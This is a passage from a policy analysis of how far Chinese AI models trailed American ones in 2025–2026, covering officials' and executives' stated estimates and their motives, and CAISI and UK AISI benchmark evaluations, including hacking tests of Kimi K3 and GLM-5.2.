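The link between R1 and the government's policy is looser. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, included a section called "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan called for America to lead in "open models founded on American values", as quoted by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Some of the practical steps were modest. One was to convene meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes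 Open Source*.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw a real shift from Biden's executive order, which had mostly ignored open models apart from requiring tests of very large ones. But he noted that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had published a report far more favourable to open models while Biden was still president, so official opinion was already moving before R1. The shock of R1 plausibly made support for open models more prominent, but the timing alone can't prove that.

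It is also unclear whether the commitment lasted. In August 2026 the White House published a 24-page national security technology strategy that listed 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy. However, the White House said the lists were not comprehensive, and a separate AI plan was still due.

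The Action Plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate. CSET's analysts thought this was clearly a response to the growing popularity of Chinese models. The order was therefore probably connected to DeepSeek, whose R1 had made Chinese models popular in the United States, but the reason for it was again their popularity, not parity with American models.

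A propaganda test can help a company choose a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how far behind China is. CAISI also measured capability, and in April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems. Regular official measurement does more than anything else that followed R1 to prevent the kind of ignorance Zegart described, because it gives officials better evidence than a former executive's impressions from a trip to China.

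### The second surprise

The reaction to Kimi K3 suggests that the alarm of 2025 did not cure American complacency. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and its scores put it close to the best American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, until then, American executives and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a lead of six to twelve months. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the release came "to the surprise of many in Washington".

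Before R1, people believed the US led China by years. By 2026 they believed it led by months, and they had an official measurement to support that. This lasting improvement counts in favour of the alarm. But they had again treated the gap on one date as if it would last. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 appeared ten weeks later, though its general benchmark scores don't show that he was wrong about cyber.

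The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after R1 (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). In July the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models (ABC News, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology*).

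The lessons people drew from K3 give some reason to doubt that alarms correct beliefs. The Next Web reported that David Sacks blamed regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted a congressional investigation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that Sacks was recommending what he had recommended for years. Zegart and Schmidt revised their views when Chinese models surprised them, but many others seem to have used the surprise as a new argument for policies they already favored.

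### American companies on Chinese models

The weakness Ball identified in January 2025 worsened before it improved. A reviewer for the newsletter Understanding AI judged gpt-oss-120b almost certainly the most capable American open model of its time, but found it weaker outside pure reasoning. By February 2026, the six best open models on Artificial Analysis's index were all Chinese, according to a Forbes article reposted in Qoshe's *The Top Open AI Models Are Chinese* (2026).

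On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on US companies' use of Chinese AI models. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months looking into the models' use at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairmen concluded that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

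IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two US companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use would not have appeared in sales figures.

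Moolenaar is a committed advocate of tougher policy towards China, and three companies are a small sample. Executives and analysts also told Olson (2026), for *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up*, that open models still account for a small share of the most lucrative business use. Even so, the report confirms that the people who saw a problem in early 2025 were right. It gives much less support to the claim that the alarm solved the problem. The chairmen's 12 recommendations included an American open-weight initiative, 22 months after Ball had pointed out the gap.

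American companies did put serious money into open models, but mostly later. The start-up Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025, two months after gpt-oss was released, according to State of AI. In July 2026, a week after the release of K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter supporting open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for the start-up Poolside's technology to build a rival to the Chinese models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026). Nvidia also has a commercial motive, because more people running models means more demand for its chips.

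Reflection released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) reports that the model scored about as well as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), in Reflection's own tests. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 in August.

Meanwhile, the condition in Ball's argument had become pressing. The House chairmen wrote that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model was about as capable at this as an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars. If American companies match it with open models, they will reduce dependence on China but give more people the same capability. An official who took only the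 lesson about competition from R1 would have missed this risk.

### Whether a false belief was needed

Critics can accept that the alarm led to improvements and still object to the exaggeration behind it. A false belief can have good results by accident, but that doesn't make it a good way to get them. If an accurate estimate would have led to the same improvements, the exaggerated one deserves no credit for them.

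The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose the true American lead is six months, but a complacent official thinks it is thirty months and an alarmed one thinks it is zero. The alarmed official is much closer to the truth and will rightly support American open models, because companies will adopt a Chinese model that is only slightly behind. The complacent official will see no need for them. But if someone proposes abandoning chip controls because China has already caught up, the alarmed official may accept the argument, while the complacent one will rightly reject it. An official who believes the lead is six months will judge both proposals correctly.

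Defenders of the alarm can reasonably reply that accurate estimates were available and changed nothing. OpenAI had given officials a good figure, Stanford's faculty knew about DeepSeek, and Schmidt had publicly withdrawn his estimate two months before R1. None of this had nearly as much effect as a Chinese app topping Apple's download chart and a crash in Nvidia's shares. Busy people respond to events, and they might not have read a careful memo that put the figure at "about five months."

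But much of what drew attention to R1 was true. The model was Chinese, free to download, cheap to use and close to o1. Those facts would have been news even if nobody had claimed that America had lost its lead. Some of the panic rested on misreadings, especially of the $5.6 million training cost, and nobody can say how much smaller the response would have been without them. Where people gave reasons for the useful changes, they cited the popularity of Chinese models and the speed of Chinese developers. Those were good reasons even with a six-month gap, so acting on them did not require believing that China had caught up.

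## How close American officials and executives said China was

In 2025, American officials and company heads usually said that the United States was ahead of China, but not by much. Officials who believed China had reached parity are hard to find, and the argument that this belief misled Washington depends on them. The table lists the main statements from that year and what each speaker wanted at the time.

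| Date | Speaker | Gap claimed | Models or chips | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Donald Trump | None stated; Americans are "always first" | AI in general | Companies focused on competing |
| 28 January | David Sacks, White House | Narrow lead: three to six months | Models | More data centres and chips |
| January | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Lead of seven to ten months in models, wide lead in chips | Both | Tighter chip controls |
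| 13 March | OpenAI | Lead "not wide" and "narrowing" | Models | Relief from state AI laws |
| 8 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Narrow lead: "not a huge amount of time" | Models | Infrastructure, light regulation |
| 8 May | Brad Smith, Microsoft | Narrow lead in "a close race" | AI in general | Exports under suitable controls |
| 10 June | David Sacks | Three to six months in models, one to two years in chips | Both | Fewer AI rules, more chip exports |
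| 11 August | Donald Trump | China has an equivalent of the H20, but Nvidia's best is five years ahead of competitors | Chips | H20 sales, with a share for the government |
| 26 September | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Almost none: "nanoseconds" | Chips | Freedom to sell in China |
| 30 September | Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Wide lead: DeepSeek "trailing far behind" | Models | Less reliance on foreign AI |
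| 5 November | Jensen Huang | China "is going to win", then "nanoseconds" behind | AI in general | Fewer state AI rules |
| 3 December | Jensen Huang | About six months in models, "generations" in chips | Both | Access to the Chinese market, more energy |

None of the officials said Chinese models equalled the best American ones. Huang came closest to claiming parity, but he was talking about chips, and he contradicted himself within ten weeks.

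### Two measurements in January

On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares crashed, Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He sounded less worried in a longer quotation printed by Townhall, where he said "We're always first" and that cheaper methods could be "very much a positive development" because companies would spend less to reach the same result. He was telling American companies to compete harder and did not suggest that China had overtaken them.

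The next day, in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks called R1 "basically comparable" to o1 and put the American lead at three to six months. The two statements are consistent because he dated o1 from its preview, about four months earlier. He was comparing R1 to a model that American companies were already moving past.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gave a longer lag because he was looking at a different model. He compared V3, R1's base model, with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before, so V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Because Sonnet was still "notably ahead" in many tests, the real lag was, if anything, longer.

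Amodei agreed with Sacks about R1, saying it essentially replicated o1 with similar results. But he thought R1 was the less impressive achievement. Like Ball, he thought training a model to reason was still cheap. Companies were spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short time, several companies could therefore make good reasoning models if they started with a strong general model. Amodei expected this to end as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

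He also thought V3's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he counted V3's weaker performance relative to the leading American models as another factor of two. A model costing an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier would therefore be on trend. He considered it new and "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

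Not everyone who wanted a tougher policy exaggerated Chinese progress. In his essay, Amodei called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated", but he still wanted tighter chip controls, including a ban on the H20. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027, and he thought Chinese chipmakers could not match American ones any time soon. His argument for controls depended on China being good at building models but short of chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, though Amodei denied that controls were a way to "duck the competition".

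### What OpenAI and Microsoft told Washington

In March, OpenAI gave a similar estimate but recommended a different policy. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House as the company's vice president for global affairs, said that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models". He thought R1 mattered because it showed that America was still ahead but that its lead was "not wide" and was "narrowing".

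Lehane then argued that state AI laws would help China, because American companies would have to obey them while states would struggle to enforce them against Chinese companies. Legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and he asked for federal protection from state rules, including rules on the security of frontier models. He also wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in Biden's chip-licensing rule, with China in the lowest, and proposed coordinated bans on Huawei's chips. Just Security reviewed submissions that organisations had sent to the White House and found concern about China's rapid progress in nearly all of them.

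Two months later, at a Senate hearing on 8 May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican chairing it, asked four executives who was winning, how close China was and how America could stay ahead. Because he asked all this in one question, each witness combined an estimate with a policy request (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Altman said the best models were American and the lead was "not a huge amount of time", then asked for infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Earlier in the hearing he had said he was proud that America was leading "so significantly".

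The other three answered for their own parts of the industry. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, said the United States was ahead in chips but that China was "certainly catching up", because a country can do a lot without the best chips. Michael Intrator, head of the data-centre company CoreWeave, thought America was ahead in infrastructure but could lose ground because of slow permitting. Smith called the race close and expected it to stay close. He thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, so he argued for exporting American technology. If Smith is right, a lead of a few months in models matters less than Amodei thinks.

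Cruz next asked about requiring government approval before companies release AI models. Altman said this would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (2025). When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not. In the same answer, he attributed his greater caution about rules to what he had learned about "how the world works" and did not mention China, though the shrinking US lead may have contributed to his change of mind.

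### Close in June, far behind in September

The administration's descriptions varied more than the executives' did, though mostly because different officials were talking about different things.

On 10 June Sacks told an Amazon conference in Washington that China was "not years and years behind us" and that the gap was perhaps three to six months. The White House later said he was referring to AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to Alper (2025), *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. A month after Sacks spoke, the administration agreed to resume H20 sales.

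Sacks used the estimate to warn against heavy regulation and to argue for selling American chips more widely abroad. In the same speech, according to The Asia Business Daily's *White House AI and Virtual Asset Chief Speaks at AWS Summit*, he said that a year earlier Americans had wrongly believed they were so far ahead that China could never catch up.

When discussing chip sales, officials emphasised how old the product was. In mid-July Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip". He said the United States should keep its best chips from China but take business away from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Trump went further on 11 August while defending a deal that gave the government 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China. He called the H20 "obsolete" and "an old chip that China already has" in another form (OPB, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia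 will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip sales to China*). At the same news conference, he said that none of Nvidia's competitors had the processing power of Blackwell, its newest design, and that "they probably won't for five years" (The National, 2025).

Of these officials, Trump came closest to claiming chip parity in his first remark, but he was referring only to Nvidia's weakened H20. Huawei could match that chip and still be years behind Nvidia's best. Trump also did not address whether Huawei could make enough chips to supply buyers.

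Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the strongest claim of American superiority on 30 September, when his department published CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Sixteen weeks earlier, Sacks had called the AI competition "a very close race".

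These statements can be reconciled. Lutnick was describing one company, while Sacks was describing a country with several strong developers. OpenAI released GPT-5 between the two statements, and CAISI's tests included it. Lutnick was also counting security and cost, on which a model can do badly even if it is only a few months behind in ability. Nobody has defined how many months count as "far behind".

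Even so, each description suited its speaker's purpose. Sacks was arguing against regulation, and Lutnick was discouraging the use of Chinese models. Both messages served the administration's aim of getting the world to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, the White House AI adviser, defined the race in those terms in September, saying "the metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A country can lead widely in sales but narrowly in capability, or the reverse, so an official who measures the race by sales can call it close or comfortable without having revised any estimate of Chinese models.

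Some evidence suggests that officials adjusted their estimates of the gap to fit the decision at hand, but it is thin and comes mostly from comparing Sacks with Lutnick. Sacks gave the same estimate of three to six months in January and June, even though he was arguing for data centres the first time and against regulation the second.

### Huang's changing answers

Huang's statements varied much more. In April he said China was "right behind" in models. On a podcast that The Singju Post transcribed in September, he mocked people who thought China could not make AI chips or was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said, arguing that Nvidia should be free to compete in China. In late October he told a Washington audience that America was "well ahead today". A week later he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", complaining about possible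 new rules in US states and about Beijing's energy subsidies for companies that use Chinese chips. In a statement later that day he again put China "nanoseconds" behind. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports this sequence.

On 3 December the head of CSIS asked Jensen Huang about the prediction. "It was a very good headline," Huang replied in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), and said that the newspaper had left out the explanation. Going through AI layer by layer, he said that China had twice as much energy as the United States, built data centres faster and was "way ahead" in open-source models. He put American frontier models about six months ahead. In chips, he said, "we are generations ahead", and he thought everybody recognised it.

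That last answer contradicts what he had said in September. Both statements were about chips, so he can't reconcile them by arguing, however fairly, that the race has several parts and China leads in some of them. But his policy position hardly changed. Both times he said Nvidia should compete in China, in September because Chinese chipmakers were almost level, and in December because the Chinese semiconductor industry was doubling every year and would soon catch up.

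McGuire, the former National Security Council official, blamed export rules for some of this. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* he called the "nanoseconds" claim "patently false" and estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's. By his account, Washington had once set a fixed limit on what companies could sell to China, but had since moved towards allowing chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones. This gives American companies a reason to exaggerate what Chinese chips can do and how many Huawei can make, because the better Huawei looks, the more Nvidia can sell. Officials therefore have reason to check such claims against other evidence before acting on them.

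These speakers disagreed much less about models than about chips. Their numerical estimates of China's lag in models ranged from three to ten months, and the longest and shortest, from Amodei and Sacks, differed partly because the two were measuring different things. Estimates for chips included "nanoseconds", one or two years, and Trump's five years, though Trump was speaking of all Nvidia's competitors.

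### What the speakers may have believed

Almost everyone who spoke about models said the United States was only just ahead, perhaps as much because it was convenient as because it was true. Claiming a wide lead would have removed the urgency from nearly every request in the table. Claiming parity would have embarrassed officials responsible for keeping America first and executives selling American products. So an official who privately thought China had caught up would still have had good reason to say it was a few months behind, and the public statements are not enough to rule this out.

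A convenient statement can still be sincere. When the podcast host raised the suspicion that Huang just wanted to sell more chips, Huang replied that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, was sure Huang knew the "nanoseconds" claim was false. He reasoned that Nvidia's engineers must have taken Huawei's chips apart, but this was a guess. Huang's own remarks in December are better evidence that he knew, since people rarely say that everybody recognises something they themselves doubted ten weeks earlier.

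There is even less evidence of how close officials thought China was. Meyer (2025) wrote on 28 January that DeepSeek appeared to have "blindsided" the administration, days after Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. This was a reporter's impression of the White House's reaction, and a surprised official could have concluded either that China was level with the US or only that it was closer than expected. Intelligence briefings and internal memos from the weeks before each decision would be much better evidence than interviews and press releases.

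If Sacks's estimates were sincere, his later remarks suggest that his views on regulation did not depend much on the size of the US lead. In 2026, after leaving the White House, he put the lead at "only six to nine months", up from his earlier estimate of three to six. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he still opposed an approval agency for AI and said that "every month counts".

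## How large the gap was when evaluators measured it

Officials and executives in 2025 mostly put China three to ten months behind in models, and few explained how they reached their figure. CAISI did not publish its measurements of DeepSeek until 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. By then the administration had written its AI Action Plan and agreed to resume H20 sales. Over the next year CAISI tested more Chinese models, the British government published its own results, and the research group Epoch AI tracked the gap separately. Most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. The gap was much smaller in contest mathematics than in hacking and long software tasks.

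### DeepSeek and Moonshot in late 2025

For its September study, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The DeepSeek models were R1, an update of R1 from May, and V3.1 from August. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, and the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark, according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. (DeepSeek's models also did worse on security and censorship.)

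In December, CAISI (2025) published many of the same scores alongside a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The American column shows the higher of GPT-5's and Opus 4's scores on each test.

| Benchmark | Best American | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, exploiting software flaws | 66.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
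| Cybench, hacking contests | 73.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 66.7 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 90.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA, doctoral-level science | 86.9 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 91.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| SMT 2025, contest mathematics | 91.8 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was at least 30 percentage points behind in hacking, 12 behind in repairing software, 6 to 14 behind in mathematics and barely behind on general knowledge. NIST said the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, that is true only in relative terms, since the American model solved 66.7 percent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, which is a 22 percent relative difference.

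CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. It did worse than Opus 4, which was then more than five months old, at hacking and software repair, which require using tools over many steps.

In September CAISI had tested only DeepSeek, which was no longer the strongest Chinese developer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, V3.1 scores 138.5 and GPT-5 scores 150. A reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released a month before V3.1, scores 145.3. Epoch AI found that the best score in the world had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, V3.1 was ten months of progress behind GPT-5, and Qwen3 was only four. V3.1's score is uncertain by several points, but Lutnick still had decent evidence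 for his September verdict on DeepSeek. He had much less evidence about China as a whole.

### How CAISI turned scores into months

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a gap of about two months, because they showed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old.

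To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. If two students each score 60 percent on different exams, nobody can tell who is better without knowing how hard the questions were. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. In its version, the odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

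odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time, which is odds of 1. An extra 400 points of ability multiply the odds by ten, and an extra 200 roughly triple them. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

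GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro solves it about 7 percent of the time. At the extremes of CAISI's error margins, that figure ranges from 5 to 9 percent.

Opus 4.6, one of the models V4 Pro matched on DeepSeek's own figures, scored 999. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro solves it about a quarter of the time. That is a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than against GPT-5.5, which had just come out.

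CAISI converted the gap from points to months by plotting each country's best models by release date and drawing a straight line through each set. The Chinese line reaches any given level of ability about eight months after the American one. This figure averages fields in which the gap differs greatly. CAISI also treated ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score.

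### Why the mathematics scores looked equal

Some of CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how uneven the gap was. The figures are again percentages of tasks solved. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap American model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, contest mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
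| FrontierScience, olympiad and research science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified, public software test | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench, unpublished software test | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

The mathematics scores are close mainly because the problems have become too easy to show the difference between the models. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 percent of the time, its odds of success are 99 to 1. Under the formula, V4 Pro's odds are a fourteenth of that, about 7 to 1, so it succeeds 88 percent of the time. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, V4 Pro succeeds nearly 99 percent of the time. The same 460 points therefore produce a gap of 43 percentage points on a hard task, 11 on an easy one and about 1 on a very easy one. PUMaC also has only 55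 problems, so each is worth almost two percentage points.

The gap reappears on harder mathematics. Aigazine reported that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on the first three levels of FrontierMath, an Epoch test whose problems are far harder than those in school contests.

Familiarity with the public software test may also play a part. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI built it and has kept it private, so developers could not have trained their models on its tasks. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on PortBench. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for the public test, but the score of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops almost identically, from 73 on the public test to 41 on PortBench. Either both companies trained towards the public test, or PortBench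 is better at separating middling models from the best ones.

The hacking results also suggest that secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. CAISI took those challenges from a public website, and V4 Pro still solved fewer than half as many as GPT-5.5. PortBench and the hacking challenges both involve long chains of work, in which small weaknesses add up. A model with a 98 percent chance of getting each step right finishes about two thirds of its 20-step jobs, while a model with a 95 percent chance finishes about a third.

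The same pattern appeared in the next Chinese model CAISI examined, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. On the mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 was practically equal to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the comparison, and beat it on one of them. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 scored 61 on PortBench, 19 points above GLM-5.2.

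### The hacking tests of 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured AI models' hacking ability separately since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

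Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that had startled Washington. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only a few tests, all on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported two main results.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working attack, using 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

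The other test was a simulated company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into fully. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 11, and the best American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself. Nobody was defending the simulated network, which makes it easier to attack than most real targets.

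These gaps are large, but they reveal little about K3's general ability. Even for hacking, the evaluators could not give a precise figure, because K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so their results compare what the models are able to do. An actual attacker might get more help from K3 than from the American models, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tests. The Decoder suggested that K3 might be weaker at hacking than at other tasks because Moonshot had trained it on American models' answers, which seldom include advanced attacks.

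### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick used its September results to argue against relying on foreign AI, so its methods deserve scrutiny. For V4 Pro, it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. It also published findings that did not support Lutnick's message, including that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent.

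The weak point in the eight-month estimate is PortBench, a private test that outsiders cannot check. As of May 2026, CAISI had not published a detailed description of it. If PortBench happened to favor American models, the estimate would be too high. UK AISI's estimate of five months for V4 Pro covers only hacking, but it gives some reason to treat eight months as the upper part of a range.

CAISI's cost comparisons deserve more suspicion than its capability scores. In September it reported that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35 percent less on average. When it compared costs for V4 Pro, it excluded every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price rule excludes the models against which DeepSeek's price advantage would look largest. V4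 Pro was still cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which was about as good at short hacking tasks. On the tasks both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI could fairly reply that a customer who needs only V4 Pro's ability would buy GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall score of 749 is close to V4 Pro's 800. How cheap Chinese models are depends on which American model the customer would otherwise have used.

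Public leaderboards seem to contradict CAISI's findings. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models and concluded that the gap had largely closed (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

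A percentage gap between two ratings has no fixed meaning, however, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro is 37 percent below GPT-5.5. Adding 5,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 7 percent without changing V4 Pro's chance of solving any given task. Stanford's 2025 comparison used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a voting site whose scale also has an arbitrary zero point. Its voters judge answers to their own questions, and if both models can answer a question well, the vote is weak evidence of which one could finish a week's programming. Stanford's small gap and CAISI's eight-month gap can therefore both be right. Stanford's may be more useful to a company choosing a chatbot to answer routine questions.

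### How far behind R1 was in January 2025

None of CAISI's studies directly tests DeepSeek's January 2025 claim that R1 performed comparably to o1. The September tests included R1, but the American models in them came out between May and August, so o1 was not among them. The tests do check two of the scores DeepSeek published for R1. On GPQA, DeepSeek reported 71.5 percent and CAISI got 72.6. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 49.2 percent and CAISI got 25.4. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token limits, so it would be wrong to treat the whole gap as exaggeration. But the gap does mean that R1's apparent equality with o1 in repairing software depended heavily on the set-up.

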